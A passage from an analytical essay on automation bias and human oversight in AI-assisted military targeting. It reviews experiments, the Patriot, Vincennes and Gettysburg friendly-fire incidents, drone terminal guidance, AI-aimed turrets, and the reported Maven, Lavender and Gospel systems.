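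However, switching isn't the same as automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn counted a switch whether the advice was right or wrong, so the fall from 25% to 16% could mean that knowledgeable people rejected more bad advice, more good advice or both. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, when guessing would give 2.5, and people who do barely better than chance have little reason to keep their first answer. The knowledgeable end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

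The study is still useful for its breadth. If a little familiarity with AI makes people rely on it more, a short course of an hour or so could make a reviewer easier to mislead. The researchers measured people's existing backgrounds and didn't give anyone a course, so the study can't show whether one would have this effect.

### The West Point experiment

Of these experiments, the closest to the military case used the same aircraft task. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

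The researchers analysed good and bad advice separately, using only the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. When the AI was wrong, the cadets had an estimated 8% chance of switching to its answer, compared with 18% for the civilians. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and AI background.

The cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft, getting 77% right in practice compared with 52% for the civilians. In one way, this makes the gap in how often the two groups were misled more impressive, since wrong advice can only mislead somebody who was right to begin with, and the cadets started with more right answers. It may also explain the gap, because people who can do a task have good reason to stick to their answers. But practice scores did not predict who would follow bad advice, so skill may not fully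 explain it.

Kahn and colleagues think that military education and exposure to AI probably helped, but they acknowledge that their experiment can't prove it, because people weren't assigned to West Point at random. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to many people. Of the 529 cadets invited, 45% took part, for a small amount of course credit.

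The under-reliance result is harder to trust. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials (229 of 516 for the cadets), which they call algorithm aversion. But only about half of those 516 trials would have included correct advice, so the cadets would have had to reject nearly 90% of it. More likely, the count includes trials in which cadets had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch, so the true rate of under-reliance could be far lower.

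Relying too little on a machine can kill people. In 1988, the crew of the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues cite this as an example, saying the crew had rejected a correct identification from the ship's combat system.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the young civilians hardly responded to the description. (The paper gives different overall switching rates in its text and its tables, so the comparison is more reliable than the exact percentages.) Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. Giving more weight to a tested system is sensible, but in this experiment the tested adviser was no more accurate than the untested one. How well test results protect an officer who relies on them depends on how realistic the tests are.

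### Time pressure, workload and a long run of good advice

Horowitz and Kahn found that switching was three to four percentage points more common in the harder rounds. They made those rounds harder by changing the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible, so their result can't be used to separate the effect of too little time from that of too little evidence. The two tend to occur together in combat. For example, a vehicle that appears briefly between buildings gives a reviewer little time and a poor view.

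Workload affects checking because reviewers who give attention to one proposal have less for the others. A reviewer with ten open proposals may examine the one with the most obvious problem and approve the rest. A light workload can also cause trouble. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that people who monitor a system for long periods may lose focus, and that some systems work too fast for people to keep up. The article is a legal argument and doesn't measure either effect.

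There is better evidence about accurate machines. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. The worked example shows how this could happen. In the large area, about one flag in three is wrong, so a reviewer who checks carefully soon finds a mistake. In the small area, only about one in twelve is wrong, so a reviewer might approve a dozen real tanks in a row and start to feel that checking is a formality.

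So a tighter mission limit could make the human check less reliable. The small area would almost certainly still be safer overall, because it has only a fifth as many wrong flags. But a commander shouldn't assume that a reviewer who caught 80% of errors in a difficult test will catch the same share when errors are rare.

### How far the results carry over to combat

No single group of participants resembles a military reviewer in every way that matters.

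| People and task | What carries over | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Students and online adults recalling a symbol | Serious stakes, at least in imagination, and real uncertainty | Relevant training, and evidence that a reviewer could look at again |
| Adults in nine countries identifying aircraft | A plausible military task with a time limit | Skill at the task |
| West Point cadets identifying aircraft | Military training and enough skill to disagree | Experience of command, combat stress and responsibility for a real attack |
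| Doctors answering medical questions | Professional expertise and advice from a language model | An enemy, sensor images and a decision to use force |

The cadets' results deserve the most weight in judging whether trained people follow bad advice about a target, and the doctors' results are the most relevant to language models that write fluent recommendations. Neither group faced an enemy trying to deceive them. The aircraft pictures gave the person a fair chance of spotting the machine's mistake, but a decoy that fools a classifier may fool a person too.

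Another difference is that the advice in the drone game and the aircraft task was wrong about half the time. An armed force would hardly field an aid that bad, and people who used one for weeks would presumably notice. The experiments were too short for participants to learn much about the adviser's record, and most gave them no feedback during the main task. Feedback can be poor in war as well, since people who inspect a strike from the air may not discover that it hit the wrong vehicle.

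Experiments usually test one person alone, whereas a military reviewer may be able to consult an intelligence analyst and a lawyer. Colleagues can catch a mistake, but having all read the same proposal can also make them more confident.

### Do the proposed remedies work?

#### Judging before seeing the advice

Asking people to answer before they see a machine's advice should at least ensure that they form a judgment of their own. Everyone who got advice in the drone game and the aircraft task answered first, and many still gave up correct answers. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice before answering, so answering first may still have helped.

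Holbrook and colleagues suggest trying measures that make people think analytically when they use AI advice in life-or-death decisions, such as giving them time to deliberate before they see the advice or showing it only when they ask for it. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on planning healthy meals, in which similar measures reduced people's over-reliance on AI.

A reviewer using a targeting aid usually looks at a vehicle only because the software flagged it, which makes an independent check difficult in practice. A force could hide the labels and mix flagged vehicles with unflagged ones, so that the reviewer had to identify each vehicle without knowing the classifier's answer. That check would be more independent, but in the large area the reviewer might have to look at up to 105 vehicles when the software had flagged between six and seven.

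#### Showing uncertainty

Reviewers need to know which proposals are doubtful, and general warnings don't show this. The robot in the drone game said it could make mistakes, and people followed it anyway. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial in medical education in which warnings that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" failed.

A confidence score for each target could direct the reviewer's attention to the weakest cases, but only if the score is low when the classifier is wrong. A tractor labelled "tank" with 96% confidence would probably get less attention than it would with no score. Designers could instead show reasons for doubt that don't come from the classifier, such as a camera angle far from any in the training pictures.

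#### Explanations and supporting evidence

Explaining a machine's advice to people has had mixed results, according to *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025). *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* compared simpler interfaces with richer ones, some of which included plain-language explanations. The design changed how often people followed the advice but didn't help them tell right advice from wrong.

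Sources can be persuasive in the same way. When the model's answer came with a supporting citation, doctors who had been wrong accepted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34% without one. But doctors who had been right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%. Differences between the questions with citations and those without could explain some of this. Still, a fall that large should worry anyone who plans to attach an intercepted phone call or a satellite picture to each proposed target. Even a genuine attachment may not establish that the person or vehicle is a lawful target.

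Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that found that the most effective designs make people think critically about the advice and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. By that standard, a link to the original video is better than a paragraph explaining why a vehicle is a tank, if the reviewer has time to watch the video.

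#### Training

The cadets rarely followed bad advice, which is encouraging, but they had been through years of selection and education, so the result doesn't show what a particular course would achieve. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, warns that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. It recommends keeping design principles consistent across system upgrades, since habits that worked with one version may cause errors with the next.

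Training also has to teach more than general suspicion. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* summarises an experiment in which a lesson about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it, but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims on their reasoning. For a military reviewer, practice with the tractors and lorries that the classifier mistakes for armour seems more promising, because it would give them a reason to reject a particular proposal without lowering their trust in the others.

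#### Minimum review times

A force could require reviewers to spend at least two minutes on each proposal. This would prevent approvals within seconds, but the drone game suggests that time alone isn't enough. Participants could look at the last picture for as long as they liked, and they still changed their answers in most disagreements. Extra time is useful if reviewers can replay a video, check a map of protected sites or ask for a picture from another sensor. Otherwise they may wait for the timer to run out.

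The rule also limits how many proposals a team can handle. At two minutes each, one person can review 30 an hour, so a force whose aid proposes 100 an hour must assign four reviewers or drop some proposals. If it does neither, commanders will be under pressure to shorten the two minutes.

#### Planted test errors

None of these experiments tested planted errors, but there is a good case for using them. Airport security systems already insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags to see whether screeners notice. A targeting team could insert images of known civilian vehicles that the classifier has labelled as tanks among the proposed targets that people review.

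Planting known errors among the proposals would measure the reviewer's catch rate, which the worked example had to assume. In the small area, a reviewer would see about 240 real proposals before meeting 20 wrong ones, and might never learn which ones were wrong. With 20 planted errors, the testers know in advance which proposals are wrong. If the reviewer caught 16, the best estimate of their catch rate would be 80%, though with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The planted errors would have to resemble the classifier's real mistakes, such as the tractors, or the reviewer could score well on the test and still miss those mistakes in use.

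Planted errors might also improve checking, because they break up the long run of correct advice. But they could also make reviewers suspicious enough to reject real targets, so the team would need to record both wrong approvals and wrong rejections. Ordinary code would have to block the release of a weapon against a planted target even if the reviewer approved it, and the team would need to test that code before planting anything in a live system.

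## What does a commander still decide when the machine does the gunner's work?

Air-defence crews have supervised machines that choose and attack targets since the 1980s. Those machines followed hand-written rules, so their mistakes did not come from training data, but they still shot down friendly aircraft. Investigators later recorded what the crews saw and how long they had to decide, conditions that laboratory experiments on automation bias can only imitate.

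### Patriot's two modes

Patriot is a US Army missile system, fielded in 1984, that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the attack, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode, the operator can abort a missile in flight.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot on and off for more than 35 years. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the system's automatic mode to Safeguard, which was built to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard needed a person to start it and then mostly ran itself, which was reasonable in a nuclear war. Patriot operates in the lower sky, where there is far more traffic and a radar track is much easier to misread. Hawley's early studies supported keeping the automatic mode off against ordinary aircraft,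 and the Army's first guidance to crews was to keep it off.

That changed in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq was firing Scud ballistic missiles, which arrive too quickly for a person to work through each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootings. According to Hawley, the war left the Army too confident in the automatic mode. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about the human side of automation, but it had no effect.

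### The Tornado

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado as it began its descent to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises how it happened.

Patriot's software identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an identification signal. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. A Tornado descending towards its airfield met them. The RAF's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

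The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent the identification signal and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

Several things could have prevented the attack. The Tornado's transponder should have replied to the signal, but it had a fault the aircrew didn't know about, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft were using, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. The people who planned the Tornado's route home hadn't taken account of where the Patriots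 were.

Under the firing rule for mission constraints, a missing answer is a reason to hold fire, but here it counted towards firing. This was because a real anti-radiation missile never replies, and a battery that waited for proof of hostility would be destroyed. But it also meant that a broken transponder made a friendly aircraft look more like a missile.

The board also found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. A short wait would likely have been enough, but the crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their exercises covered generic threats and spent little time on false alarms.

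The US investigation found no negligence and described the shooting as "perceived self-defense", according to the American Forces Press Service (2004). That seems fair to the crew, because most of the decisions that led to the two airmen's deaths, such as how broad to make the criteria and what to teach, were made long before the symbol appeared.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but told crews to keep the launchers on standby, so the system couldn't fire until somebody brought a launcher back to ready.

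On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18 jets were flying back to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq. According to the official summary, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, another battery reached the same conclusion and thought the missile was heading for it. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that they were seeing the same real missile. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

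Hawley describes the launch order differently. In his account, electromagnetic interference with the radar had caused the system to report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The tactical director at the command centre said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. He either didn't know or forgot that they were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor flew to where the false missile should have been, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

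The two accounts may describe the same words, since Hawley calls the instruction tantamount to an order to engage. The second look was a real safeguard, because no launcher could fire on standby. If Hawley is right about what the instruction meant, the person in charge of that safeguard removed it without realising that he was approving an attack.

The agreement between the batteries was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because they used the same type of radar and the same software, and each report made the next one easier to believe.

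Somebody could still have aborted the missile in flight. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he hadn't done so. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crew probably never knew that they were firing at an aircraft. (Central Command said in 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.)

After the second shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission from an Air Force controller for each launch. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time for that, so the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

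### What the Defense Science Board and Hawley concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths. But two of the 11 engagements by US batteries (18%) hit friendly aircraft.

The base rate explains much of that. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days, against nine enemy missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. The worked example with the tanks had 20 civilian vehicles for each enemy one. Two mistakes in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. That would be an excellent error rate for any classifier in a laboratory, but it still meant two wrong attacks for every nine right ones. For 99% of the engagements to be right, with the same nine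 missiles, Patriot could have made only one mistake in about 450,000 sorties.

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls:

- The encrypted identification system performed very poorly. Exercises had shown this many times, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
- Air-defence systems didn't share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and its crews were trained to trust the software. That would suit a heavy missile attack but didn't suit a sky full of friendly aircraft.

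Its main remedy for the third problem was to give operators more oversight and control through changes to the software, displays and training. It also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, which limit where the weapon may fire and would work even when identification fails.

Hawley agreed that people should make the final decision, but he was less confident that they could. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests before the war had shown Patriot misclassifying tracks. The developers didn't fully fix the problem, and the crews' training didn't cover it. Users went on believing that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions and train them by drills. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot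 missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had also become less skilled at following other air traffic because they had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years.

By 2017 Hawley had become more pessimistic. He called an automated system with a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system", and he was no longer sure what adequate training would be. Supervisors have to stay alert through long stretches when nothing happens, then understand a complicated situation in about a minute. Hawley thinks it may be unreasonable to expect people to do this reliably. He says the Army improved its training after 2003 and accepted that the system is sometimes wrong, but that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when something unexpected happened.

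He doesn't want the automatic mode removed, because a crew that insists on checking each missile will lose if dozens arrive together. His complaint is that Patriot's operators could watch the machine work or switch it off, but had few chances to influence what it did while it was running.

### The Vincennes had good data

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's sensors mostly worked, but the crew misread the data.

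The USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that the Iranian air force also used. The airliner was climbing in a civilian air corridor and sending a civilian identification code. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a US Navy history, reconstructs how the crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter diving at them.

An operator picked up a military identification code, most likely from a fighter still on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and assigned it to the airliner. The equipment's listening area didn't follow the airliner automatically, so the operator had to move it by hand. A sailor checked the airline timetable but missed the flight, partly because the room was dark, the time zones differed and the flight was 27 minutes late.

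Then the ship's combat system, Aegis, changed the airliner's track number to match the one another US ship was using. It gave the old number to a distant US Navy jet that was descending towards its carrier. The captain asked about the old number and heard that the aircraft was descending at 450 knots, which described the Navy jet, not the airliner.

The captain had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire. Meanwhile, one of his guns had jammed, and the ship had turned so sharply that loose objects flew across the control room. He fired after nobody answered the ten radio warnings his crew sent on distress frequencies. The crew sent no warnings on the frequencies that air traffic controllers used.

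Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) that Aegis had performed as designed and collected accurate data. He added that it was never meant to identify types of aircraft, and that people had to make that judgement. The Vincennes is therefore a poor example of a crew rejecting a machine's correct identification, though Kahn and colleagues use it as one, because Aegis did not assess whether the contact was an airliner. It had the correct altitude, but the people who needed that information didn't get it.

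Crowe blamed the displays for some of this. The large screen didn't show whether a contact was climbing or descending, so officers had to look back and forth between displays to find out. He thought the mistaken altitude probably wasn't decisive, and that the captain had acted reasonably given what he was told. But some other officers in the Gulf believed the captain's aggressive handling of the ship had put him in that position.

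David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate Sides, correctly concluded that the contact was an airliner. He saw it climbing steadily, detected no fighter radar, and got no reaction when he pointed his own missile radar at it. But he assumed that Vincennes had better information because it had Aegis, so he didn't tell anyone.

CNAS is more hopeful and suggests that better software for combining data might have prevented the attack. It might have, if it had shown the captain that the airliner was climbing. But the software that reassigned the track number was also combining data, in that case from two ships.

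### The same mistake in 2024

Better equipment hasn't ended these mistakes. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also uses Aegis, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Nobody died. The ship had been defending its group against Houthi missiles and drones. The jets appeared on its screens as "unknown" contacts, and the crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The Navy later spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

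U.S. Fleet Forces Command names three causes, all human: too little training with the rest of the group, poor cohesion across it, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, which roughly means people speaking up when they think a decision is wrong. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone did speak up over the radio, calling "Stop shooting at us". Word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread through the carrier group in the next few minutes, but no orders followed.

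Fixed rules can misclassify targets, and so can people with accurate instruments. A veto works only if somebody has a reason to use it in time. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire, but they saw nothing on their screen that gave them a reason to. Carlson, on the Sides, had a reason but didn't control the weapon. More operators with the same screen wouldn't have helped in either case, but a working link to headquarters or a display that showed the climb might have.

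### How terminal guidance works

An AI gunner divides the work differently. In Ukraine, a growing number of small attack drones carry software for terminal guidance, which steers the drone through the last part of its flight. The idea is old. CNAS dates the first mass-produced American weapon of this general kind to 1943, when a torpedo called Fido began homing in on the sound of German submarines. The learned version follows a picture:

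1. A pilot flies the drone by watching live video from its camera.
2. The pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen.
3. The software locks on, which means that it follows that object from one video frame to the next.
4. The drone steers itself to the object and hits it.

The pilot does steps 1 and 2 and the machine does steps 3 and 4, so the drone is semi-autonomous under the US definition.

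Armies want terminal guidance because the radio link tends to fail as the drone descends, when hills and buildings come between it and the pilot and it gets closer to any jammer that the target carries. The video then breaks up, and the drone usually misses unless terminal guidance lets it carry on without the pilot.

#### The last moment to stop it

The pilot can stop the attack until just before impact if the link works and the design accepts an abort command. Once the link fails, the pilot can no longer intervene. Because that could happen straight after the lock, a careful pilot has to treat the decision to lock on as the decision to attack.

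The time between lock and impact depends on the drone's distance from the target. The next table shows how far a civilian car moving at 15 metres per second could travel in that time if the drone flies at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour).

| Distance at lock | Time to impact | Distance the car travels |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 20 seconds | 300 m |
| 1 km | 40 seconds | 600 m |
| 2 km | 80 seconds | 1,200 m |

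Drone makers compete to lengthen the distance at which their software can lock on to a target, because locking on from farther away gives more protection against jamming. But the pilot then chooses the target from a smaller, blurrier picture, and more can change before the drone arrives. The drone takes 20 seconds to cover 500 metres and 80 seconds to cover two kilometres, and in that time the crew of a targeted vehicle could climb out and surrender unseen.

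#### What do the hit rates measure?

The most quoted figures come from Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), she estimated that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. These ranges are broad, and they don't come from a controlled comparison in which similar pilots attacked similar targets with and without the software.

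Companies' own claims deserve more caution. Auterion, which sells guidance computers for drones, announced in July 2025 that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 kits under a Pentagon contract. It advertises the ability to follow a moving target from about a kilometre away. The order's size shows that buyers think the kits are useful, but the advertised range doesn't establish how the software performs in smoke or among several similar vehicles.

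A hit rate also measures only the gunner's work of hitting the marked target, and leaves out whether the commander chose the right one. Suppose pilots launch 100 drones and choose the wrong target 5% of the time. If 15% of the drones hit what the pilot marked, an average of 14.25 will hit the right target and 0.75 the wrong one. If 75% do, the averages rise to 71.25 and 3.75. Wrong targets still make up 5% of the hits, but each mistake by a pilot is five times as likely to end in a hit on the wrong target. The higher hit rate also means that the army needs fewer drones for each target, and that fewer of them miss and land somewhere nobody chose.

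#### Wrong locks

The machine can add its own mistakes. A tracker follows whatever looks most like the object it was just following, so if a tank drives behind a barn and a lorry comes out the other side, the tracker may continue with the lorry. It may also drift from a vehicle to its shadow or a bush, which wastes the drone but is less likely to hurt a civilian. Neither Bondar's estimate nor Auterion's advertised range covers how often a tracker switches to another vehicle. A commander who uses drones on a road shared with civilians needs to know that more than the hit rate.

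What the software does after it loses the target matters even more. There are three broad choices:

- **Abort.** The drone gives up the attack. This wastes some good chances.
- **Continue to the last known position.** The pilot at least chose that place, although something else may be there by now.
- **Look for another match.** The drone searches nearby for an object of the same class and attacks that.

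With the third choice, an AI gunner becomes an autonomous weapon mid-flight. The pilot selected one tank, but the software may select a different vehicle, so the classifier's errors begin to matter as they did in the worked example. Ordinary code could prevent this by enforcing a fixed limit, without having to recognise a tank. It could forbid any new lock after the first, or stop the attack if the drone's own instruments put the tracked object farther from the target's original position than the target could have travelled.

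#### From a target to an area

Commanders may send some drones to an area without choosing a target. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that the V2U, a Russian attack drone, can search for and select targets by itself. Ukraine had recovered some of these drones and published a description of their parts, which included a computer capable of running image-recognition software. This is decent evidence of what the drone could do but weaker evidence of how Russian commanders use it, because investigators usually can't tell from a wreck whether a person picked the target, and the claim comes from Russia's enemy.

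A software change can make a drone search a chosen area for targets instead of attacking a chosen target. The drone looks the same from outside, but the commander's decision is very different. An officer who sends it to search a wood has judged only the wood, and has not looked at a particular target as a pilot does before locking on to a tank.

### Who authorises each burst from an AI-aimed gun?

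Small drones are hard to shoot down with a hand-held gun because of their size, speed and changes of direction. Several companies therefore build machine-gun turrets with machine-learning software that finds a drone on camera, predicts where it will be and aims the gun. One is the Bullfrog, made by the American company Allen Control Systems. According to Wired's *The AI Machine Gun of the Future Is Already Here* (2024), a person has to approve the Bullfrog's attacks for now, but it can technically work without one.

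A person can authorise such a gun to fire by approving each burst, by approving each target and letting the gun fire as many bursts as it needs, or by switching it on for a period and supervising it. Approving each burst gives the most control in theory, but a drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 600 metres in 20 seconds, and the gun may need several short bursts to hit it, with a correction after each. By the second burst, the person is only confirming that the gun should continue firing at a target they have already approved. Approving each target avoids this repetition and still leaves the person to make the important decision, which is whether to fire at that target. If ten drones arrive together, approving each target also takes too long.

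Older guns that defend bases against rockets and mortar shells use the third method. A speaker at a meeting described in ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) said the commander still makes the decision to attack, because the commander chooses when to activate the gun, watches it and can switch it off at any time. Participants asked whether a person could step in fast enough. The speaker answered that the gun operated only for limited times, which is true and useful but doesn't quite answer the question. A commander who switches the gun on for an hour is still making a single decision about every shell that arrives in that hour.

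The speaker also said that nobody had reported any civilian harm from the system in 11 years. The type of target probably explains much of this record, since a mortar shell in flight has no crew and no civilian version. The gun also fires rounds that destroy themselves if they miss.

A turret that shoots at drones keeps some of these advantages, since a mistaken attack destroys an unmanned aircraft, but it loses others. Both sides in Ukraine fly some of the same commercial models, so identifying the model doesn't always show whose drone it is, which is the same problem as with the Tornado. Bullets that miss a low-flying drone can also hit people or buildings beyond it. The best safeguard against that is to limit the directions in which the gun can point, using a mechanical stop or ordinary code, so that it can't fire towards a village or its own side's trenches however high a confidence score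 the software gives a target.

### Four questions about each case

The table compares the cases on who chose the target, what they knew, how long they had and whether they could stop the attack.

| Case | Who chose the target | Information | Time | Could a person abort? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and the Tornado | Software classified it and the crew fired | A missile symbol and no identification reply | About one minute | Yes, even after launch |
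| Patriot and the F/A-18 | Software reported a missile and the command centre gave the order | Matching reports from two batteries | Short, with no exact figure in either account | Yes, even after launch |
| Vincennes | The captain | Accurate sensor data, wrongly passed on | Less than five minutes | Yes, before launch |
| Drone with terminal guidance | The pilot | Live video until the lock | Often minutes before the lock, then seconds | Only while the link works |
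| Drone that searches an area | Software, within limits set by a commander | What the commander knew at launch | None at the moment of attack | Only if there is a link |
| AI-aimed turret | Software proposes, and a person approves a target or a period | A camera picture, or nothing about the individual drone | Seconds | Yes, between bursts |

The ability to abort is a poor measure of how much control a person had. Both Patriot crews could have destroyed their own missiles in flight, but neither had any reason to think they should. A drone pilot can't abort if the link fails right after the lock, but one who had watched the target for several minutes and seen its gun, its markings and the road around it made more of the decision than either Patriot crew did.

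That holds only if the pilot saw the vehicle clearly and the software keeps tracking the same one. A pilot who marks a few grey pixels at two kilometres because the software has drawn a box around them knows little more about the target than the Patriot crew knew from their symbol. In that case the machine is doing part of the commander's work as well as the gunner's.

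## What does a commander still decide when AI proposes the targets?

A targeting aid does part of the commander's work from the start, because its list of proposed targets largely determines which ones people consider. The attack itself may use an ordinary weapon with no learned component, such as a cruise missile that flies to fixed coordinates, and making that missile more accurate would not correct an error in the list.

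### How data becomes a list of targets

The US military's main targeting aid is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir makes. The work goes roughly like this:

1. **Collect.** The software brings satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals into one program. Maven combines more than 150 inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).
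2. **Label.** Learned components classify what the sensors have found. For a fixed site, such as a naval base, the label may come instead from a database that analysts filled in years earlier.
3. **Rank.** The software puts the possible targets in order of importance and suggests a weapon for each.
4. **Review.** Analysts, imagery specialists and lawyers check the proposals, and a commander decides which to attack.

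In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) compares choosing a target in Maven to ordering a takeaway from a menu of suggestions. He reports that the US military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, and takes fixed targets from a list it has compiled over decades.

People do most of their checking near the end, after the software has chosen what to show them. A reviewer can remove a bad target, but may have little reason to if the screen shows only the evidence that put it on the list. Maven also drafts a legal justification for each strike, according to Air Force Times. A lawyer who starts from that draft may find it hard to reject, much as the doctors in the medical experiment found wrong answers harder to resist when they came with a citation.

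The commander still decides whether to attack each proposed target. The command also makes earlier decisions that affect every proposal, such as what the software looks for, how high a score it requires, how many targets the staff should produce in a day and how many people check them.

### Lavender and the Gospel

The most serious allegations about targeting aids concern Israel's war in Gaza. The Israeli publication +972 Magazine (2024) described a system called Lavender, citing six Israeli intelligence officers whom it identified only by initials.

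According to these officers, Lavender was designed to mark all suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, as potential targets. It reportedly gave people a score from 1 to 100 (Fortune, 2024), so somebody had to choose the score at which a person became a potential target.

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings as targets. According to The Conversation, it generates targets "almost automatically", and a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory". A third system, Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerted the military when people on Lavender's list returned home, often to their families.

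The Israeli military has confirmed very little of this.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Israeli intelligence officers use AI in Gaza | Confirmed |
| Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants | Alleged |
| About 10% of Lavender's targets were wrong | Alleged |
| Some reviews of a target took only 20 seconds | Alleged |
| Officers could adopt Lavender's lists without checking them thoroughly | Alleged |
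| The army's bombing policy was "extremely permissive" | Alleged |
| The Gospel can produce 100 targets a day | Alleged |

Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists but disputed the account of what people did. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the military says the output is only advisory and people make the key decisions, whereas +972 described human review as "a rubber stamp".

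Both descriptions could be accurate. An officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has made the final decision, and the software's output was formally only advice. The main disagreement is over how often the officer's decision differed from the software's recommendation, and neither side has published that figure.

The alleged 10% error rate probably means that one in ten people on Lavender's list didn't belong there. It can't mean that Lavender wrongly marked one in ten of Gaza's civilians, because Gaza had about two million people, and around 200,000 mistakes would be several times the alleged length of the list. If one in ten people on the list didn't belong there, and the list did reach 37,000, about 3,700 people were marked by mistake, though not necessarily attacked. Lavender's alleged error rate is lower than the one in the worked example with the tanks, where almost a third of the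 flags were wrong, but its list is thousands of times longer.

One person spending 20 seconds on each name could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. At ten minutes each, it would take about three years. Twenty seconds is also less useful for checking a person than a vehicle. A reviewer might see at a glance that a "tank" is a tractor, but a photograph can't show whether a man belongs to Hamas. To find out, the reviewer would have to read the intelligence behind the score.

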